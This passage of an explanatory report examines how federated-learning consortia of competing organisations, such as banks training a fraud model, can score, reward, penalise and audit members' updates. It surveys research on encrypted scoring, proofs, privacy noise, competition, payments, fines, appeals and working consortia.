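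The score also gives free riders too much credit. In one of the paper's examples, a member that adds nothing to any group receives 0.75 out of a total of 3, a quarter of the reward, although its Shapley value would be zero.

### Computing scores under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) uses it to test members' models while keeping both the models and the test data secret. The server combines the encrypted models and runs the test, and members decrypt intermediate results for the steps that the encryption cannot handle. The server learns how many predictions were right and uses that number to calculate the scores.

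A faster version uses two servers. The models stay encrypted, but each member splits its test data into two random-looking parts and gives one to each server. The servers can also skip any test example that two models both classify correctly, because the average of those models will almost always classify it correctly too.

Zheng and colleagues calculated Shapley values for five members over ten rounds of training on handwritten digits. This took about 17 minutes without encryption, 76 hours with one server, 11 hours with two, and three hours with two servers and skipping. The error in the scores was below 0.001 for the two encrypted versions without skipping and about 0.006 with skipping. A much simpler model, trained on bank marketing data, took 49 minutes with one server and just over two minutes with two.

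RONI would take less computation, since it tests six models per round instead of 31. The server could also leave a rejected update out of the new model without seeing that update. However, the digit model was tiny by current standards, and the computation needed rises with model size.

The method also requires a lot of trust, because all the members share one decryption key. A bank that obtained the encrypted updates from the server could read its rivals'. Zheng and colleagues assume that nobody colludes, because the parties are law-abiding organisations with reputations to protect.

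### Proving that an update meets agreed limits

A zero-knowledge proof lets a member show that a statement about its update is true without revealing the update. In RoFL, members prove that their updates are below a size limit. If a proof fails, the server abandons the round.

Lycklama and colleagues found that limits on update size stopped an attacker from installing a backdoor with one enormous update. The limits did much less against backdoors for rare inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style, because few honest updates counteract those backdoors. Forged invoices, which only one bank in the fraud consortium has seen, would be a similar target.

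The proofs slow training and increase the amount of data members send. For a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 parameters and 48 members, a round took 21 seconds with secure aggregation alone and an estimated 37 minutes with proofs for every parameter. Checking a random sample of parameters cut this to just over two minutes, although members still sent 24 times as much data. Accuracy fell only from 86% to 85%.

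Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, support a wider range of checks and can remove a bad update without abandoning the round. One of the checks they tested, Zeno++, is close to RONI. It accepts an update u if

γ⟨v, u⟩ − ρ‖u‖ ≥ −γε

As in *Zeno*, u is the member's gradient and the ρ term penalises large updates. The gradient v comes from a public dataset, so the first term estimates how much a small step against u would lower the loss on that data. ε allows for small errors. The check is an approximate add-one test, but it needs public data, which an attacker can study to design an update that passes.

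The members check each other's proofs, and nobody learns anything about an honest member's update except that it passed and what can be inferred from the total. The coordinator gets a pass or fail instead of an impact score. It could use these results to assign penalty points, but it could not average scores over many rounds to detect small amounts of damage.

With 100 members, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round for digits and 20.5 seconds for CIFAR-10, where each member transferred 132 MB. To limit time and data transfer, it compressed the CIFAR-10 updates from 273,000 numbers to 10,000, which lowered accuracy by about 7%. On the simpler datasets, the checks worked about as well as without encryption.

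Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that EIFFeL is secure if the number of malicious members is less than (n − 1)/3, rounded down. With five banks, the limit is 1, so the guarantee does not cover even one malicious bank. The consortium would need at least seven members to tolerate one malicious bank.

### Running the test in protected hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program inside. Each bank would check this statement before sending its encrypted update. The program would then decrypt the updates, run RONI, and release only the new model and whatever scores the banks had agreed to share.

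The program computes ordinary impact scores, so the protection doesn't make them less accurate. Encrypting memory slows the computation, but far less than homomorphic encryption does. The program can also reject an update without revealing it.

The banks would have to trust the chip's maker and inspect the program, since the hardware would run a biased test just as it would a fair one. The hardware can also fail, as it did in 2018, when the Foreshadow attack extracted secrets from Intel's version, SGX.

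### What the scores give away

Zheng and colleagues concede that no system like theirs can prevent all leaks, even with the updates hidden, because the scores contain information about members' models and test data.

If the coordinator scores updates separately on forged invoices, and only the fifth bank's update reduces errors on them, it can infer that this bank has probably been a victim of that fraud. If the coordinator reports separate scores for each bank's examples, a large improvement from the fifth bank's update on bank A's examples suggests that the two banks have similar customers.

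A curious coordinator could also choose validation examples to answer a particular question. It might test every update on payments to one company to learn which bank serves that company's customers. One round would give only weak evidence, but the coordinator could repeat the test throughout training.

The banks can limit this by agreeing in advance on the validation categories and the number of tests. They could also publish only whether each update passed. But less detailed results would make it harder for a bank to show that its update was wrongly rejected because the validation set lacked its kind of fraud.

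### How privacy noise blurs the test

Differential privacy adds random noise to the results to limit what anyone can infer about one record or one member. If each bank adds noise to its own update, the noise affects the impact test much more than it affects the shared model.

The earlier one-parameter model starts at 0 and should be 1. An honest bank in a consortium of five sends an update of 1, and the coordinator tests it at its weight of one fifth. The loss falls from 1 to 0.64, so the score is −0.36. If the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, its update looks harmful about 16% of the time. If all five banks send an update of 1 with this much noise, the noise partly cancels, and the average update makes the model worse only 2.5% of the time.

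Noise with a standard deviation of σ also biases the score, raising its average by σ²/25. At σ = 3, the honest bank's average score is 0. With more noise, the bank looks harmful no matter how many rounds the coordinator averages. This may help explain why heavy privacy noise led to every member being flagged in the card-company simulation described earlier.

Testing a smaller step reduces the bias. If the coordinator applies a twentieth of the update instead of a fifth, the average score at σ = 3 is −0.075. But a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the coordinator needs about 60 rounds for the average to be two standard errors below zero.

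Lycklama and colleagues say that the noise needed to hide individual updates makes a model much less useful and is impractical in many situations. With protected hardware, the consortium could instead test the exact updates and add noise only to the combined model. It could add a separate, smaller amount of noise to the scores before releasing them.

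## Whether the record gives competing organisations reason to trust each other

A bank that trains a model with its rivals has to trust that they will not damage the model, that they will do their share of the work, and that whoever scores the updates will score them fairly. An impact record is good evidence about damage that the validation set can detect. It is weak evidence about contribution, because a free rider can have a clean record. The consortium would therefore need contribution scores as well. The record is no evidence that the scorer is fair, because the scorer produces it.

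The bank also worries that rivals who behave honestly may still use the better model to take its customers, and even a perfect record would not remove that worry.

### When sharing also helps a rival

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, study this problem with a model of two firms that sell competing products. Each firm can improve its product by training on its own data, or the two can train together. More data means a better product, but each extra unit of data adds less than the one before. The parameter γ measures how easily customers can replace one product with the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the products are interchangeable). When each firm sets the price that suits it best, its profit is

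profitᵢ = [(2 − γ²) · Vᵢ − γ · Vⱼ]² / [(1 − γ²)(4 − γ²)²]

where Vᵢ is the quality of the firm's own product after training and Vⱼ is the quality of its rival's.

Suppose both products start with a quality of 10, and training adds the square root of the amount of data. Firm A has 64 units of data and firm B has 36. If they train separately, A's product reaches 18 and B's reaches 16. If they train together, they have 100 units and both products reach 20, so both improve but A loses its lead.

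| γ | A's profit alone | A's profit together | B's profit alone | B's profit together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 34.2 | 59.3 |
| 0.8 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 30.9 |
| 0.95 | 22.2 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 9.3 |

At γ = 0.5, both firms gain. At 0.8, A loses 2.7 and B gains 17.5, so B could pay A to join and still come out ahead. At 0.95, A loses more than B gains, so B cannot afford to compensate it. In this example, A joins without payment if γ is below about 0.73, and B can profitably pay it to join if γ is between about 0.73 and 0.93.

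Meng and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally. The firm with less data always wants to join, but the firm with more data wants to join only if competition is weak enough or the gap in data is small enough. A subsidy helps only at intermediate levels of competition.

In this model, firms that join contribute all their data. An extra unit of data raises the quality of both products equally, and a firm's profit depends more on its own quality than on its rival's, because 2 − γ² is larger than γ whenever γ is below 1. The risk is therefore that A never joins, and an impact record can do little about that. It would correctly show that B harms nobody. Contribution scores would not determine B's payment either, because A's price depends on its lost profit.

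The result that firms hold nothing back depends on the generous assumptions that contributing data costs nothing, that the firms' data don't overlap, and that every unit of data is equally useful to both. A bank that has to pay staff to clean and label its records could still have a reason to do less than it promised.

Fraud detection is probably a favourable case, since few customers choose a bank for its fraud model. A consortium that trained a model to price loans might be closer to the bottom row of the table.

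### Keeping rivals in separate groups

A coordinator can arrange the training so that a bank doesn't help its rivals, instead of compensating it for doing so. *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes FedEgoists, a method that divides organisations into separate coalitions under two rules. A member may benefit from others only if somebody else benefits from it, and its data must never help a competitor, even indirectly. For example, if bank A's data improve bank C's updates, and C's updates improve the model of A's competitor B, then A has indirectly helped B.

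The coordinator needs to know who competes with whom and how much each member's data would help each of the others. It then forms the coalitions in three steps:

1. Find groups that contain no competitors.
2. Within each group, keep together members that are connected by benefits in both directions, directly or through others, so that everyone gives and receives.
3. Merge coalitions if the larger one brings more benefit and breaks neither rule.

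Chen and colleagues prove that no coalitions in the resulting division could gain from a merger that the rules allow. This does not guarantee the best possible division. Suppose A and B compete, C and D compete with nobody, and each bank's data would help every other bank by one unit. The division {A, C} and {B, D} allows no further merger and has a total benefit of 4, but {A, C, D} and {B} would have a total of 6.

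The method suits organisations that mostly serve different markets, such as regional banks. If all five banks in the fraud consortium compete nationwide, no two can be in the same coalition, so each trains alone.

Chen and colleagues also assume a trustworthy coordinator, perhaps an industry association, whom members tell in confidence who their competitors are. Scoring impact separately on each bank's examples could help estimate which banks benefit from which others, but only once the banks have begun to train together. The rule against free riders is lenient, because a bank can satisfy it by helping one other member very slightly.

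### Members that leave when the model does not suit them

A bank may apply a simpler standard and use the shared model only if it beats the bank's own. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated members that behave this way. In each round, a member tests both the shared model and its own model on its validation data. If the shared model is no better, the member rejects it and sends no update.

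Under this rule, ordinary federated averaging failed. The first shared model was an average of very different models and worked badly for many members, who rejected it. The coordinator then had fewer updates, so the next model was worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with data that differed between members, participation averaged 11.3% and the final accuracy was 16.6%.

Yashwanth and colleagues propose FedUCA, which adjusts members' weights to keep them interested. Each member removes its own contribution from the shared model, mixes its own model back in at various weights, and measures the accuracy of each mixture on its own data. It then sends the coordinator the lowest accuracy it will accept and a curve fitted to these results. The coordinator looks for weights that minimise how far members' accuracy falls below what they will accept.

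FedUCA raised participation to 53% and accuracy to 66.9%. Plain averaging's bad start explains part of the difference, since the method reached 47.7% when every member had to take part for the first five rounds. Even with FedUCA, almost half the members stayed out of a typical round.

These results show that reducing a member's weight because of its impact record can give it a reason to leave. For example, if the fifth bank's own model catches 85% of the fraud it faces, the shared model might catch 87% when the bank has its full weight but only 84% when the consortium halves it. The bank would then do better with its own model, and if it left, the consortium would lose its knowledge of forged invoices. The consortium would benefit from its departure if the bank was doing harm, but not if a flawed validation set had only made it look harmful.

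FedUCA has the opposite weakness, because a bank that exaggerates its minimum may get more weight than it deserves. Yashwanth and colleagues assume that members report truthfully. They think repeated dealings and institutional accountability make this reasonable, and they leave defence against attackers to other methods.

### Paying members for help and charging them for harm

Money lets a consortium reward or charge a member without changing its weight in the model. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, compare two payment rules in a setting where one member's data can make the model worse for another. Member i's benefit from training is

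benefitᵢ = 1 − (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ)^(−β)

Here sⱼ is the amount of data that member j contributes, and wᵢⱼ is its usefulness to member i, which is negative if the data do harm. β, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly extra data stop helping. Contributing data also has a cost.

One rule pays or charges each member until its benefit equals its Shapley value. The other, the externality mechanism, refunds members' costs and taxes the benefit they receive, at rates that make the best outcome for the group also the best choice for each member. Under both rules, the payments add up to zero, so the consortium needs no outside money.

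When nobody's data do harm, the externality mechanism never leaves a member worse off than it would be alone. The Shapley rule does not guarantee this when members' data differ. It also encourages members to contribute more than is worthwhile, because the Shapley value includes a member's effect on small groups, where extra data matter more. In a three-member simulation using handwritten digits, everyone stayed under both rules when contributing was a small burden, but some members left under the Shapley rule when the burden was greater.

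When data can do harm, a member whose net effect on the others is negative ends up worse off under the externality mechanism than it would be alone. The net effect is the sum of the member's usefulness to each of the others, weighted by how much a little more useful data would matter to each. For example, if the fifth bank's data have a usefulness of 0.3 to two banks and −0.2 to the other two, and extra data matter equally to all four, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = +0.2, so the bank is worth keeping even though it harms two of the others.

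The Shapley rule can get such decisions wrong. Alkarmi and colleagues simulated three members with fully compatible data and a fourth whose data differed. When the three slightly harmed the fourth, the rule compensated the fourth member, so it stayed even if it mildly harmed them too. When the fourth benefited slightly from the three, it had to pay, which gave it a reason to leave even if its data were slightly useful to them.

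A small consortium would struggle to use the externality mechanism, because the theory requires at least three members, counting the owner, to benefit from each member's data. It therefore doesn't cover a bank whose forged invoices help only one other bank. It also treats a member's benefit as the accuracy of its own model, and so ignores any customers it loses to a rival with a better one. Meng and colleagues do model firms that compete for customers, but those firms never harm each other through the data. Banks in a consortium may do both.

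### When a penalty works and when it backfires

Many consortia would prefer a simpler rule, such as a fine for each flag on a member's record. Whether fines encourage honest work depends on how much more often the test flags dishonest members than honest ones.

The table uses invented money values and flag rates from earlier examples. Membership is worth €10,000 a round to each bank after costs. A bank that cheats saves another €17,000. The test flags an ordinary honest bank in 3% of rounds, an honest bank with unusual data in 10%, and a cheating bank in 20%. Each figure in the table is the bank's average gain per round after fines.

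| Fine per flag | Ordinary honest bank | Honest bank with unusual data | Cheating bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €50,000 | €8,500 | €5,000 | €17,000 |
| €200,000 | €4,000 | −€10,000 | −€13,000 |
| €400,000 | −€2,000 | −€30,000 | −€53,000 |

The lowest fine leaves cheating more profitable than honest work. The middle fine deters an ordinary bank from cheating but drives out the honest bank with unusual data, and the highest drives out everyone. Cheating stops paying for an ordinary bank at a fine of €100,000, but the honest bank with unusual data starts to lose money at the same fine, so no fine both deters cheating and leaves that bank clearly better off as a member.

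A cheating bank that learns the validation examples and trains on them might cut its flag rate from 20% to 3%. It would then pay no more in fines than an ordinary honest bank and keep its €17,000, however large the fine. A larger fine increases the incentive to train on the validation examples, because each avoided flag saves the bank more money.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, analyse the general case. They call it gaming when a member raises the measured score without improving the model's real value, and describe the payoff from an action as

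payoff = V − α · D

where V is its value to the member before penalties, D is how often the platform detects a violation, and α is the strength of the penalty. If α is too low, harmful gaming still pays. If α is too high, members also give up useful cooperation, such as pooling their audits, because it exposes them to more penalties.

Kim and colleagues state that the penalty needed to stop gaming is never higher than the penalty at which useful cooperation ends. But their proof allows for cases where no penalty can stop gaming and preserve useful cooperation, as a simple example shows. If gaming is worth 6 more than honest work and raises the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.3, stopping it takes a penalty α of 6 / 0.2 = 30. If useful cooperation is worth 2 more than working separately and raises the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.2, members abandon it once α exceeds 2 / 0.1 = 20. A better test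 that detected gaming at a rate of 0.7 would lower the penalty needed to 6 / 0.6 = 10, so any α between 10 and 20 would stop the gaming and preserve the cooperation.

A consortium should therefore improve the test before raising the fine. Kim and colleagues recommend mixing public tests with private ones, limiting what members learn about their scores, and concentrating audits on the members with the most opportunity to game the system. Their method for dividing a limited audit budget is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of what the best possible division would.

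Rewards have the same measurement problem. Sharing out a fixed sum also gives each bank a reason to lower its rivals' scores, as in the earlier hospital example. Paying a fixed rate per point would remove that reason, but the consortium would then need a budget that can vary with the scores.

### Rules for using the record

The effect of fines and rewards also depends on the agreement between the members. GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* (2026), written for public-sector projects, lists what such an agreement should cover, including how members join, leave and are suspended; the quality and amount of data they must contribute; what happens if their updates are poor, out of date or minimal; and who has access to metrics and logs. The list doesn't include an appeals procedure, which a consortium that acts on impact scores would need.

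Barbereau and colleagues suggest that a financial regulator could oversee training for a group of banks, since it has no commercial interest in the model. The regulator could also hold the validation set so that no bank controls it. But the same regulator may supervise the banks, and a bank might fear that repeated bad scores would lead to an inspection. The consortium's agreement would have to limit how the regulator can use the scores.

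*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) divides authority among several parties. It is written for academic medical centres and draws on early work for a federated network at the US National Cancer Institute. A committee with representatives from the participating sites approves the system and oversees the modelling, while each site sets its own access rules. Projects with sensitive data or complex models get closer review, including tests of the model's resistance to attack and checks on the people in key roles. The framework is a set of illustrative guides that nobody has yet validated as an assessment tool.

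Banks could divide authority over the impact record in the same way. One party would choose the validation examples, another would run the test, and a committee would decide on penalties. The bank concerned and any bank that had accused it would not be allowed to vote.

Detailed scores can expose a bank's business to its rivals and make the scoring easier to game, but the bank needs them to appeal. A reasonable compromise is to tell each bank its own total after every round and release the breakdown by type of fraud once the consortium has retired the validation examples used to calculate it. An independent auditor would see everything.

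Barbereau and colleagues point out that each new participant adds less as a model approaches its highest achievable accuracy, so early members may value later ones less. If the first five banks have raised accuracy from 70% to 90%, a sixth with equally good data may add only half a point. The consortium should not compare the sixth bank's score with the scores the first banks earned when the model was poor.

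One flag is enough to justify leaving out one update. Suspending a bank should require a pattern of harm that also appears on a second validation set from a different source. Before expelling a bank, the consortium should also investigate its data and give it a chance to correct any fault. An accusation of deliberate poisoning needs evidence from outside the model, such as altered records or messages between staff.

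*How a member appeals.* A workable procedure might run as follows:

1. The consortium sends the bank its scores, the number of validation examples of each type, and the reason for the decision.
2. The bank identifies what it thinks the validation set lacks and supplies examples or names another source for them.
3. A reviewer who works for neither the coordinator nor a rival checks the labels.
4. The reviewer recalculates the bank's past scores with the new examples and publishes the outcome to the members.
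5. If the appeal succeeds, the consortium corrects the record and returns any fines.

During the appeal, the coordinator can keep leaving out the disputed updates, but the bank should still receive the shared model.

In the forged-invoice example, the reviewer would have to decide whether the validation set was representative. With five forged invoices among 10,000 validation transactions, the fifth bank's update had an impact score of +0.08 percentage points. If the reviewer replaces 35 ordinary transactions with forged invoices, the score becomes −0.06 and the update passes. But if forged invoices make up only 0.05% of transactions, the original set was representative, and the bank would have to base its appeal on how much each missed invoice costs. The consortium should agree on those costs before anyone appeals, because afterwards every bank will know which figure favours it.

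Barbereau and colleagues list settling disputes as one of the coordinator's tasks. That may work when two banks disagree, but a coordinator should not judge complaints about its own scores.

An auditor could check the coordinator by recalculating a random sample of scores from the stored updates, models and validation examples. If the coordinator had falsified 5% of the entries, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. The auditor could also submit test updates of known quality under a bank's name, with that bank's consent, and check that they get the right scores. Since recalculation cannot expose a biased validation set, the auditor should also examine how the coordinator chose the examples.

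Storing the evidence conflicts with privacy. GovTech Singapore's *Reference Deployment at a Glance* describes an audit layer that records participants' activity, metrics, alerts and the evidence needed for review. But GovTech Singapore also says an agreement should cover deleting intermediate files where required. If the coordinator deletes individual updates after each round, no reviewer can recalculate the scores. The banks could agree to keep encrypted copies until the deadline for appeals.

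### What working consortia do

The MELLODDY project is a good test of whether direct competitors will train a model together. Ten pharmaceutical companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained models that predict how chemical compounds behave. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026), the data included more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements on over 21 million compounds.

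All ten companies got better models, but the gains were modest. The companies' own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 on one measure of predictive performance. The shared model closed about 4% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, which would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71. On another measure, it closed 2% of the gap.

These results show what each company gained, but not whether its data helped the others. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) reports that the platform had run in production for three years with decentralised administration, and lists weighting partners as an option for future work. The companies therefore cooperated for years without a way for the platform to give one partner more influence than another.

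A shared impact test would have been difficult because the companies treat chemical structures as sensitive intellectual property. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the similarities between different partners' compounds are too sensitive for the partners to calculate in full. A common validation set of unpublished compounds would reveal much more. Each company could still test the shared model on its own compounds, which is enough to decide whether to stay in the consortium.

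Newer drug-discovery projects use different arrangements. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) describes TuneLab, through which Eli Lilly gives other companies access to some of its models and trains those models on their data in return. One company runs the system. In FAITE, a pilot project, five companies are testing whether federated learning can improve models for biologic drugs such as antibodies.

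Barbereau and colleagues identify three established health-care federations run by consortia, one of which trained a tumour-detection model across 71 sites on six continents. They class all three as collaborative rather than competitive. The only competitive case in their comparison is Google's Gboard keyboard, where a single company controls the whole system. These examples are therefore weak evidence about how rival banks would behave.

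Public guidance also focuses on what members get from the shared model. GovTech Singapore recommends checking whether the model harms or under-serves particular participants, and separately testing whether abnormal updates can distort it. How accurate the shared model is for a participant doesn't show how that participant's update affects the model. The Swift experiments described earlier likewise reported how much the shared model outperformed one institution's own model.

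A brief search in December 2026 found no working consortium that publishes an impact test for each member. The search did not cover banking consortia and was too limited to show that none exists. Companies may run such tests privately, because publishing the results could embarrass a partner or reveal something about its data.

### Measurement as a substitute for trust

Measurement can arguably replace much of the trust that rivals lack. A bank doesn't have to believe in its competitors' good intentions if it expects the test to catch harmful updates and the agreement to penalise them. Kim and colleagues take this approach when they treat members as strategic players and look for rules that make it in members' interest to work honestly. Measurement also lets each bank in a consortium of five concentrate on judging one coordinator, whose work an auditor can check, rather than four competitors.

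The opposing view is that the banks must already trust each other before they can measure contributions. They first have to agree on a coordinator, a validation set, the weight given to different errors and the penalties. Those decisions largely determine who will pass, and banks that suspect each other will argue over every one.

Etic Lab, a research and design consultancy, reached a similar conclusion from a 2020–21 project on data sharing between charities. The Open Data Institute, which funded the work, reports that a successful federation depended on shared goals and values, which partners could not take for granted. Richard Woodall of Etic Lab said that "technical fixes in themselves will achieve nothing" without collective organisation to manage them. Charities have less reason than banks to fear each other, so if they had to build agreement first, rivals probably will too. But the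 project reached only the design stage, with two organisations, and did not test whether measurement could have helped.

MELLODDY fits neither view neatly. Its members were rivals, and the platform did not yet weight them by contribution, but each could protect its own data and check that the shared model was better than its own. Members that gain from cooperating, and can leave if they stop gaining, may not need to know exactly what everyone else contributes. They can tolerate free riding as long as it doesn't take away their gains. Poisoning is harder to tolerate, because both the coordinator and a member that checks only its own accuracy may miss a backdoor.

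The two views differ mainly on whether banks can check the test more easily than they can check each other. Some parts of the test are clearly easier to check. An auditor can recalculate a score in minutes, while inspecting a rival's fraud records could take months and may be illegal. But no calculation can settle whether the validation set was well chosen, because that depends on a judgement about which frauds matter.

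The banks could find out how good the test is before they rely on it. GovTech Singapore advises starting a federation with two or three participants and adding others once the system is stable. While the federation is small, the coordinator could calculate impact scores without imposing penalties, and an auditor could submit updates known to be harmful, honest, or honest but unusual. If the test rejected too many honest but unusual updates, the banks could improve the validation set before anyone loses money or membership because of a score.
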